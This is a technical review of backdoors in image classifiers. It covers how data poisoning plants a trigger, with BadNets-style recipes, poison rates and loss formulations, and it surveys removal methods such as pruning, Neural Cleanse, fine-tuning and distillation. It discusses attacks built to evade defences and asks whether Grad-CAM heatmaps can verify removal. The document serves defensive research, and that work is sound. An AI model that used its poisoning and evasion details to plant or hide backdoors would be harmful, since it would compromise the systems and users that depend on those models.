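# Whether explanation methods can verify that neural network backdoors have been removed

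## Backdoors and what it means to remove one

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network give an answer an attacker chose in advance whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. The rule can stay hidden because nobody writes down a network's rules. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's answers fit a set of examples, and someone who tampers with those examples can add a rule that is hard to find in the weights afterwards. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A backdoor in an image classifier makes it choose one particular class, called the target class.

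Researchers have proposed many removal methods, which change a trained network so that its backdoor stops working. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the defences operate on a network that has already finished training. Checking whether a removal has worked is a separate problem. Hoang (2025), in *Illuminating the Black Box*, argues that practitioners can verify a removal and diagnose a failing one early by using heatmaps, pictures that highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to the network's output. Whether that is right depends first on what "removed" means and how one measures it.

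### Planting a backdoor by data poisoning

The best-known way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated on digit and traffic-sign recognisers. In the version that later papers use most, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small white square, and a target class, such as "airplane", then stamps the square into the corner of a few per cent of the training images and relabels them "airplane". The network then trains as usual on the mixture of clean and poisoned images.

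In a typical experiment, Hoang used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Hoang poisoned 1,500 of its 50,000 training images, or 3%, with a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of each 32-by-32 image. The resulting network classified 82.49% of ordinary test images correctly and labelled 96.51% of test images with the square "airplane".

Nothing in the training procedure has to change for this to happen. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts:

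$$\sum_{\text{honest images}} L(f(x), y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned images}} L(f(\tilde{x}), t)$$

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output *f* moves away from the label. The honest images *x* have their true labels *y*, and the poisoned images *x̃* are all labeled with the target class *t*. The poisoned images show cats, trucks and ships, and share only the square. A rule that links the square to "airplane" therefore makes the second sum small, and it adds almost nothing to the first sum because honest images do not contain the square.

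In their original experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels as the trigger, and they reported success with poisoned images making up 10% of the training set. (Rates of 1% and 5% are now the most common, according to Abad, Krček and colleagues.) Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and in every case the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, while the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For traffic signs, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the sticker, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, and it made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office.

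They observed that a user who tests the network on ordinary images learns nothing about the backdoor, since those images never trigger it. They also found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network's last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for visual features) that became active only when the sticker was present. Grad-CAM, the method behind Hoang's heatmaps, reads from that same layer, so there is some reason to hope that a heatmap might show a backdoor.

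### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and the right baseline

Two numbers describe a backdoored network. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images *from other classes* that the network assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered non-target images classified as } t}{\text{all triggered non-target images}}$$

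Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude the target class from the test set. This is sensible because, if the target class is "airplane", a network that labels a triggered airplane "airplane" is correct, and its answer isn't evidence of a backdoor.

A removal method should bring the ASR down, but it cannot be expected to reach zero. Even a network that nobody ever poisoned makes mistakes, and some of them land on the target class by accident. The size of this baseline follows from the clean accuracy. A ten-class network with 82% accuracy misclassifies 18% of images, and each image has nine wrong classes to go to. Averaged over the possible target classes, and if the trigger itself does not disturb the network, the share of other-class images that end up in the target class is

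$$\frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{\text{number of classes} - 1} = \frac{18\%}{9} = 2\%.$$

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested a BadNets trigger on a never-backdoored CIFAR-10 network with 95.07% accuracy. They measured 0.57%, close to the 0.55% the formula predicts.

Many papers nevertheless treat 10% as the mark of a clean ten-class network because a random guess would hit the target class one time in ten, although a trained network does not guess at random. A clean network does score about 10% if the target class's own images are counted. If the target class is airplanes and the network is 82% accurate, correctly recognised airplanes contribute 8.2 points and other images misclassified as airplanes contribute about 1.8. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports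 about 10%, 1% and 0.5% for clean networks on datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Each figure is one divided by the number of classes, which is what counting the target class's own images would give.

The interpretation of Hoang's main result depends on the baseline. After removal the ASR was 5.52%, which Hoang calls "well below random baseline (10%)". If the count left out airplanes, as the standard definition requires, 5.52% is nearly three times the 2% expected from a clean network of that accuracy. If the count included them, 5.52% is lower than the share that correctly recognised airplanes alone should contribute, which would suggest that the square now makes the network misclassify even real airplanes. Neither interpretation is certain, because the 2% is an average over target classes, and a network that often confuses birds with airplanes could exceed it without a backdoor.

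Such doubts can be settled by measuring the baseline instead of calculating it. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measures it with a "never-poisoned twin", a second network trained with the same recipe and random seed but with no poisoned images or, in most runs, at most ten. The CIFAR-10 twins accepted as clean score between 0.6% and 4.5%, so the baseline varies from one attack to another. Even ten poisoned images can raise it. For a trigger blended faintly over the whole picture, networks that had never seen the pattern scored 2–3%, while twins that had seen ten poisoned images scored 11–16%.

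A useless network can also have a low ASR. For example, a network that labels every picture "truck" has an ASR of zero for the target class "airplane". Xu and colleagues therefore require a minimum clean accuracy before they credit a removal. This problem arises in practice. When Abad, Krček and colleagues ran existing defences on ImageNet-1K, a large image collection with a thousand classes, several left the network with accuracy near zero. Yet papers report clean accuracy less often than they should. In the papers Abad, Krček and colleagues surveyed, about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences came with an ASR, but only 48% and 39% came with a clean accuracy.

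*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) addresses how good overall accuracy can hide local damage. In a ten-class test with equally sized classes, a one-point drop in overall accuracy could come entirely from a ten-point drop in a single class.

### What "removed" can mean

The least demanding claim is that the original trigger no longer works. The evidence for this is an attack success rate (ASR) close to the trigger's rate on a never-poisoned network, and clean accuracy that has not collapsed. Abad, Franch and colleagues observe that most defences stop here.

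The claim that no other trigger works either is much stronger. An attacker may have planted several triggers for the same target class, and *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, allows for this in its description of the attack. The network may also respond to patterns that nobody planted. Abad, Franch and colleagues applied a removal method called neural attention distillation to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, and the ASR of the original triggers fell to 7–10%. They then computed small pixel changes for each image separately, and these still caused the networks to classify 63–85% of images as the target class.

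That result needs careful interpretation, because suitably computed pixel changes can also fool classifiers that were never poisoned. Abad, Franch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and steer the search to shift the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger did. This makes it more likely that the search has found the backdoor rather than an unrelated weakness, but the decisive comparison would be the same search on a network without a backdoor.

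Supporting the claim that no trigger works requires a search for triggers, a control network, and an argument about the patterns the search did not try. Finding a working trigger refutes the claim. If the search finds none, the evidence for the claim is only as strong as the search, because no one can test every possible image.

The most demanding claim is that the network retains no internal trace of the backdoor from which the behaviour could quickly return. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly define "complete backdoor unlearning" as the state in which the backdoor's effects are entirely gone and the network performs on ordinary images about as well as one that never had a backdoor. Outputs alone cannot show that no trace remains, so testing the claim requires disturbing the network and checking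 whether the behaviour returns.

Min and colleagues tested networks cleaned by five removal methods, which had reduced the attack success rate to between 0.8% and 4.2%. They retrained the networks for five passes over about 1,000 images, only five of which carried the BadNets trigger. The attack success rate rose to 100% for all five methods but stayed below 1% for a control network that had never had the backdoor. The control is essential because with ten triggered images, even the clean network began to learn the backdoor.

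So a network can pass the usual test with an ASR of 1% and still contain nearly everything needed for the backdoor to work again. That may be tolerable for someone who will use the network unchanged against an attacker with one known trigger. But a low ASR is a poor reason to trust the network if others will retrain it, or if the attacker can keep sending it inputs and adapting to its outputs.

### Whether the checker knows the trigger

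The checks available also depend on whether the checker has the trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor for an experiment always have it, as does a company that discovers the poisoned images in its own training data. Someone who downloads a finished network usually does not have the trigger, and may not know whether there is a backdoor. Wang and colleagues assume the defender has only the network, some correctly labelled images and computing power. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concentrated on finished networks because many organisations get their models from outside and can see little or none of the training data.

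A checker who knows the trigger can measure the ASR directly by stamping the trigger on test images and counting how often the attack succeeds. Hoang's heatmap score, the trigger attention ratio, divides the heat in the trigger region by the heat in the object region. Computing it requires triggered images and the trigger's exact position, which are also enough to compute the ASR. The heatmap is therefore a less direct test than the ASR of whether the original trigger still works.

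An explanation method is useful here only if it reveals something that the attack success rate (ASR) misses. It might show that the network still responds to the trigger square after the square has stopped changing its answer, or it might reveal a failed removal earlier than the ASR does. Both are possible in principle but need to be tested experimentally.

A checker who does not know the trigger cannot compute either number, because they have no pattern to stamp on the images and no region in which to add up the heat. They can still make heatmaps of ordinary images, but those images do not set off the backdoor, so there is little reason to expect the heatmaps to reveal its rule. The checker can try to reconstruct the trigger by trigger inversion, an automated search for a pattern that pushes images into one class. An ASR or heatmap score computed from the result applies to the reconstructed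 pattern, which may not be the attacker's.

In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call complete removal an unsolved problem and write that "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

A checker who knows one trigger can establish that it has stopped working and can use it to make the images for a retraining test. However, the checker is no better able to tell whether the attacker planted a second trigger than someone who has only the network. Most heatmap demonstrations come from researchers who planted the trigger themselves, while the people who most need reassurance have never seen it. Heatmaps, and explanations of neural networks generally, should therefore be judged by which of the three claims they can support (that the original trigger fails, that every trigger fails, or that no trace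 remains), and whether they can do so for a checker who does not know the trigger.

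## How backdoors are removed

A defender who wants to remove a backdoor usually has a small set of correctly labelled, trigger-free images, often about 5% the size of the training set. Some methods delete suspicious neurons, some reconstruct the trigger and train the network to ignore it, and some retrain the whole network without locating the backdoor.

### Pruning

Pruning switches off selected neurons by fixing their output at zero. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method, relies on the observation that some neurons stay almost inactive on ordinary images and respond only to the trigger. The defender, who does not need to know the trigger, runs clean images through the network and prunes the least active neurons. The defender then fine-tunes the network, which means training it a little longer, on the same clean images to restore lost accuracy. However, a neuron can serve both the backdoor and ordinary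 recognition, and pruning then leaves it in place because it is active on clean images.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from 2021, also needs only clean images. It searches for the small disturbances that most damage the network's answers when applied to its neurons, then prunes the neurons most sensitive to them. A backdoor that runs through less sensitive neurons stays in place. The defender also has to choose a cut-off for sensitivity, and has little to guide the choice without triggered images.

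Reconstructive neuron pruning first maximises the network's error on a few clean images, so that it loses its ability to classify ordinary ones. *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea and argues that suppressing normal classification exposes the backdoor, because the two work largely independently. Other tools can then examine the resulting network.

All these methods use a stand-in for a quantity that the defender cannot measure without the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, define it for neuron *i* as the average change in the neuron's activity when the trigger *δ* appears:

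$$\text{TAC}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x)\big]$$

They found that the rankings used by existing pruning methods often agree poorly with this one. Even a good ranking may not be enough to remove a backdoor, because networks are redundant. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the top 1% of backdoor-related neurons were enough to make the attack work, yet they had to prune close to 30% of the neurons in one layer of a traffic-sign network to stop it.

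Fine-tuning after pruning can also bring the backdoor back. When Iwahana and colleagues pruned a CIFAR-10 network using their own estimate of the ranking, the ASR of the BadNets trigger fell from 100% to 37.74%, but fine-tuning returned it to 100%. On the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, the ASR fell to 0.30% after pruning and rose to 98.81% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning images contained no trigger, so they could not have taught the network the backdoor again, and enough of it must have survived pruning for fine-tuning to restore it. A defender who tested the network after pruning but before fine-tuning would have greatly underestimated the final ASR.

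### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. A small patch is enough to send almost any image to the target class, while sending every image to some other class takes a much larger change. The method therefore looks for the smallest patch that works for each class in turn. It describes a patch by a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*, whose value at each pixel runs from 0 (keep the image) to 1 (replace it with the pattern), and solves

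$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; L\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images *x*. The first term is small when the stamped images land in class *t*. The second penalises the size of the mask, and *λ* sets the balance. Wang and colleagues adjusted *λ* during the search so that the patch redirected more than 99% of the images.

The result is one candidate trigger per class, with mask size *s*. An outlier test then looks for a class whose candidate is suspiciously small:

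$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose the median size is 60 pixels, the MAD is 8, and the candidate for one class is only 15 pixels. Its index is its distance from the median, 45, divided by 11.9 (the MAD times a standard scaling constant, 1.4826), or about 3.8. The method flags candidates that are smaller than the median and have an index above 2. All six backdoored networks in the original experiments scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. But in a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

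Neural Cleanse gives the defender a suspected target class and a reconstruction of a possible trigger. When the original trigger was a white square, the reconstruction had the right position and nearly the right size. But in two networks backdoored with a Trojan attack, which designs its trigger to activate particular internal neurons, the reconstructed trigger appeared in a different part of the image and was smaller than the original, by about 6 times in one network and 11 times in the other.

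To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those, kept the correct labels and trained each network on this set for one pass. This reduced the attack success rate from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six networks. Training on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four BadNets networks, so the reconstructed trigger mattered in those four.

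In one of the Trojan networks, after the neurons that the reconstructed trigger activated were pruned, that trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender without the original trigger could have measured only the 10.1% rate.

Other triggers can also survive. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, and a single run of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one. Three runs reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%. Large triggers can escape detection because they are no longer much smaller than the patches needed to make the network predict an ordinary class. On the traffic signs, this happened once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image.

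Neural Cleanse does poorly in current comparisons. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) tested it on backdoored networks of four architectures, trained on four datasets. It ranked the correct target class first in 35.1% of cases, against about 80% for two newer detectors. It was weak on WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, so there is no patch to find.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced BTI-DBF in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*. The method reverses the order of the search by first trying to separate the internal features that the network uses for ordinary recognition from those that the backdoor uses. It then searches for image changes that alter the backdoor features but not the ordinary ones. The defender can fine-tune the network on the resulting images with their correct labels,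 or use the reconstructed trigger to clean incoming images.

The separation step can fail. *BAN* (2024) writes it as a search for a mask *m* over the internal features *g(x)*, where *h* is the rest of the network:

$$\min_m\; L\big(h(g(x)\cdot m),\,y\big) - L\big(h(g(x)\cdot(1-m)),\,y\big)$$

The mask should keep the features the network needs for the correct label *y* and exclude the backdoor's. But nothing limits its size, so the search tends towards a mask full of ones, which counts every feature as ordinary, including the backdoor's. How well BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger also depends on the attack. *REFINE* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets trigger but produced something very different from the original when the trigger was a picture blended faintly over the whole image. Methods that build on BTI-DBF have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues point this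 out for path-aware minimisation, a more recent removal method that uses BTI-DBF to generate triggered images.

For each class, Iwahana and colleagues calculate the smallest shift in the network's last internal layer that would move every clean image into that class. An unusually small shift marks the target class, and they then train the network to give correct answers despite that shift. On CIFAR-10, the method identified the target class for all six attacks they tried. The shift is a list of numbers rather than reconstructed pixels, so a person cannot inspect it as a picture. The method also assumes a single target class.

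### Fine-tuning on clean images

The simplest approach is to keep training the network on clean images. The backdoor causes no errors on those images, so ordinary fine-tuning creates little pressure to remove it. Results vary with how the network is fine-tuned. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten passes of fine-tuning with heavy image augmentation reduced the ASR of BadNets to 17.18%, compared with 93% or more after Wang and colleagues' single pass. Li and colleagues suggest that some augmentations, such as black borders around shifted images, happened to resemble the trigger and helped the network to unlearn it.

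Newer versions of fine-tuning force larger changes to the network. FT-SAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation to try to suppress the weights the backdoor depends on. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. Feature shift tuning (FST) pushes the network's internal features away from those associated with the backdoor. I-BAU alternates between finding image changes that cause mistakes and training the network to resist them.

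After FT-SAM or FST, the defender can inspect only the new network. I-BAU also computes image changes to use in training, but these may not resemble the attacker's trigger. A backdoor can survive any of the three methods if the training does not disturb the features the backdoor uses.

### Distillation from a teacher

Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean images to make a "teacher", then trains the other copy, the "student", to classify the same images correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps. An attention map here summarises where a layer is active. With *F* as the layer's output and *c* running over its channels, each of which responds to some visual feature, the version that Li and colleagues used in their main experiments is

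$$A(F) = \sum_c |F_c|^2$$

and the penalty for a mismatch at each layer is

$$\left\lVert \frac{A(F_\text{teacher})}{\lVert A(F_\text{teacher})\rVert} - \frac{A(F_\text{student})}{\lVert A(F_\text{student})\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images to make a teacher, then trains the backdoored network with a penalty for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. Each map is divided by its norm, so the comparison depends on where the activity is and not on how strong it is overall. NAD needs clean images but not the trigger. Across six attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.04% to 7.22%, while Fine-Pruning reduced it to 67.00%. However, Li and colleagues set the weight of the penalty separately for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack cannot do. The teacher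 is also not guaranteed to be free of the backdoor, because it starts as a copy of the backdoored network. Fine-tuning alone, which produces the teacher, left the Trojan attack with an ASR of 71.76%.

Later papers report less favourable results for NAD. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticise NAD for the ASR it leaves and the accuracy it loses. In the 2026 comparison by Arazzi and Nocera, NAD left an average ASR of 12.7% and had the second-lowest clean accuracy of the five methods, at 64.5%.

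Li and colleagues also proposed attention maps as an intuitive way to evaluate removal methods. Using them to evaluate NAD risks circularity, because NAD trains the network to produce maps of a certain kind. The training covers only clean images, so a map of a triggered image could still be informative. But a normal-looking map is weaker evidence of removal when the removal method itself optimised maps. The concern may extend to Grad-CAM, which is calculated differently but also starts from the activity of a convolutional layer.

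### Gradient ascent on triggered images

Normal training changes the weights *θ* in small steps that reduce the loss. Gradient ascent takes steps in the opposite direction. The defender applies it to triggered images *x̃* with the attacker's label *t*, so that the network becomes worse at giving the attacker's answer:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(f(\tilde{x}),\,t)$$

Here *η* is the step size. This kind of removal, which Hoang monitored with heatmaps, requires the trigger or at least a set of images that contain it.

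Gradient ascent has no natural end, because the usual loss grows without limit as the probability of the attacker's answer approaches zero. The defender has to stop in time or mix in ordinary training on clean images to protect accuracy. Ascent also teaches the network only what not to answer. The network may learn that an image with a white square is never an airplane, even when the image shows an airplane, and the square would then still control the output. Training on triggered images with their correct labels avoids this particular problem.

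| Method | Needs the trigger? | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, ANP | No, clean images only | Which neurons it pruned |
| Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF | No, clean images only | A reconstructed trigger |
| FT-SAM, FST | No, clean images only | Nothing beyond the new network |
| I-BAU | No, clean images only | Image changes that cause mistakes |
| NAD | No, clean images only | Attention maps of teacher and student |
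| Gradient ascent | Yes, or images containing it | Nothing beyond the new network |

### How unevenly the methods work

Iwahana and colleagues compared eight existing methods with their own, giving each defender 5% of the training data. They poisoned 10% of the training images. Their BadNets trigger was a picture of a sunflower, so the results may not apply exactly to a white square. Trojan used a small sunflower with a transparent background, and Blend laid a faint picture over the whole image. WaNet warped the image, IAB generated a different trigger for each image, and Lira used a learned, nearly invisible trigger. The table gives the ASR for some of the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image classifier. SAU is a relative of I-BAU.

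| Attack | Before | Fine-Pruning | ANP | FST | FT-SAM | SAU | Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 2.67% | 100% | 2.78% | 1.29% | 10.88% |
| Trojan | 100% | 2.11% | 100% | 80.29% | 2.06% | 1.71% | 0.98% |
| Blend | 99.91% | 13.96% | 91.12% | 36.19% | 4.50% | 0.84% | 1.69% |
| WaNet | 99.59% | 0.79% | 1.48% | 2.23% | 1.28% | 1.57% | 0.52% |
| IAB | 98.81% | 0.32% | 0.83% | 0.98% | 1.01% | 0.58% | 0.38% |
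| Lira | 99.98% | 0.24% | 99.93% | 19.88% | 0.50% | 0.86% | 0.11% |
| *Average clean accuracy* | 93.73% | 93.48% | 89.88% | 93.44% | 92.86% | 89.96% | 92.24% |

Fine-Pruning had no effect on BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the table, but almost eliminated four of the others. ANP worked well against BadNets but left Trojan, Blend and Lira with attack success rates above 90%. These failures can't be detected from clean accuracy. After Fine-Pruning, the BadNets network classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly, nearly the same as before, and still assigned every triggered image to the target class.

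FT-SAM was less reliable outside this table. On the traffic signs, it left BadNets at 100%, Blend at 60.78% and Trojan at 43.53%. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-50, it left BadNets at 26.27%. ANP reduced BadNets to 4.40% on ResNet-50, but clean accuracy fell to 15.44%. SAU was more consistent, though it lowered clean accuracy by eight points against BadNets on ResNet-18.

The same method can also give different results against the same type of attack in different studies. After Fine-Pruning, Blend's attack success rate was 93.62% in Li and colleagues' experiments and 13.96% here, with a different network and different settings. A defender therefore cannot infer from published results that a method worked on a particular network, and has to check the network itself. Even low attack success rates should be compared with a clean baseline. FT-SAM's 2.78% against BadNets is more than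 three times the roughly 0.8% expected from ordinary mistakes at that accuracy, although only an otherwise identical network trained without poisoned data could show whether the backdoor causes the difference.

### Removal guided by an explanation

Two methods from 2026 use a diagnosis of the network to decide what to change. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a small network that labels computer traffic records as benign or malicious. They poisoned 1% of the records by setting one of the 121 input features, the maximum "time to live" of a packet, to 66, when normal values ran from 62 to 64. The network then labelled malicious traffic with this value as benign.

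The network's neurons output either zero or a value proportional to their input, so for any single record the calculation before the final step reduces to a weighted sum of the features. The contribution of feature *j* to record *i* is

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

where *x* is the feature's value and *β* its weight in that sum. Høyheim and colleagues calculated these contributions, grouped records with similar ones, and asked which features differed most between groups. One group consisted of 3,233 records that all had the value 66. They then traced the active paths, the chains of connections through neurons with non-zero output, and deleted the connections from the suspicious feature that this group used frequently.

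Before the removal, the network correctly identified only 5.19% of malicious records with the trigger. Afterwards it identified 90.91%, the same rate as on malicious records without the trigger. In a second experiment, with a two-feature trigger, the removal raised the figure from 0% to 90.48%. The explanation helped to find the feature and the connections to cut without retraining, but the evidence that the removal succeeded came from testing the network on records with the trigger.

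The method also needs data that contain the trigger, although the defender does not have to know which records contain it. It cannot distinguish a backdoor from a strong accidental correlation, so an expert has to judge whether the feature's influence is suspicious. Høyheim and colleagues planted both backdoors themselves in a single dataset. A named feature with a fixed place in the input is also easier to isolate than a pattern of pixels in a photograph.

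Arazzi and Nocera address the harder case of a defender with clean images and no trigger. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's weights *W* unchanged and trains a small added correction *ΔW*. They train one such correction towards each class and measure its relative size and its alignment with the existing weights. If the network already contains a shortcut to a class, the correction should be small and well aligned:

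$$\text{score} = z(\text{alignment}) - z(\text{relative size})$$

Here *z* measures how unusual a class's value is compared with those of the other classes. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. The test is then repeated with artificial images generated from the network, and agreement between the two tests is taken as a sign of confidence. If they disagree, several classes are considered.

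They then reconstruct a trigger for the suspected class, much as Neural Cleanse does. If the trigger is compact, they train the correction to give the right answers on images stamped with it. A large, diffuse trigger suggests that the reconstruction has failed, so they fine-tune on clean images instead.

The diagnosis ranked the correct class first in 86.7% of backdoored networks when 20% of the training images were poisoned. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the whole procedure caught 96% of target classes when 20% of the images were poisoned, but 42% when 1% were. It also raised false alarms on 25% of 48 clean networks, though the unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by at most 4.7 points.

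In cases where the diagnosis was correct, the repair compared with older methods as follows, averaged over datasets, architectures and attacks:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Average ASR after removal | Median ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arazzi and Nocera | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

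Their method kept the most accuracy, while I-BAU and NAD removed more of the backdoor on average but lost much more accuracy. Their method's average attack success rate (ASR) was higher than its median because it failed badly in a few cases, though many results were reasonable. For BadNets on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the average ASR was still 46.1%.

Even after the diagnosis, checking the repair requires a trigger. If several classes are suspect, Arazzi and Nocera repair each in turn and keep the repair that makes the attack collapse. Observing that collapse requires setting off the backdoor, but the defender they describe has no triggered images. The defender could use a reconstructed trigger instead, but the result can be very misleading, as with the Trojan network that scored 10.1% on one trigger and 87.3% on the other. The same difficulty arises with a stealthy trigger spread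 over the whole image, which Arazzi and Nocera designed to evade their own method. Its ASR swung between 0% and 100% from one training pass to the next, so whether the backdoor was gone depended on when the defender stopped training.

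## How a heatmap is computed and what it leaves out

An attribution method gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to one output of the network, and a heatmap shows those numbers as colours over the image. The output is usually the score for one class, before the network converts all the scores into probabilities. Contribution can be defined in several ways, which can produce different heatmaps for the same network and image.

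### Methods that score pixels and patches

The input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers, measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly:

$$M_{ij} = \max_r \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ijr}}\right|$$

Here *y^c* is the score of class *c*, and *x* is the brightness of the pixel in row *i* and column *j* in colour *r* (red, green or blue). One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every pixel. Because the formula takes absolute values, pixels that raise the score look the same as pixels that lower it.

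Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so they can miss an input's contribution when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, *f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 its gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen with a trigger that has pushed the target class's score onto a plateau. Slightly dimming the trigger barely changes the score, although deleting it would change the network's answer.

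Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline *x′*, usually a black image, to the real image *x*:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so *x* gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change. The contributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. In practice the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image. Because the factor in front of the integral is the pixel's difference from the baseline, a black trigger pixel gets a contribution of exactly zero when the baseline is black, however much the network relies on it.

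Even well-founded methods can divide credit for the same output differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a method from the economics of cost sharing gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. It would be similarly unclear how to divide credit between two parts of a trigger that work only together.

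Occlusion produces a heatmap without using gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across the image and recording the class probability at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian but not the ball in the picture, the prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity in a region is therefore poor evidence that the prediction depends on it. This is a reason for caution about the attention maps in neural attention distillation, which record only activity.

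LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum *g* to the results:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

In this formula *z* is an altered copy, *z′* lists which patches are visible in it, *f(z)* is the class probability, and *π(z)* gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weight of each patch is its contribution. LIME needs no access to the network's internals, but explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes in 2016. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly with the method used to divide the image into patches.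 If a small trigger shares a patch with the background, LIME cannot separate the two.

Several other methods are variations on these. Guided backpropagation computes input gradients but passes only positive signals back through the network. SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, and feature ablation blanks out pixels in groups.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with a convolutional layer inside the network, normally the last one, as a compromise between recognising whole object parts and keeping track of where they are. The output of such a layer is a stack of small grids, one per channel. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight and adds up the weighted grids:

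$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \text{where}\quad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

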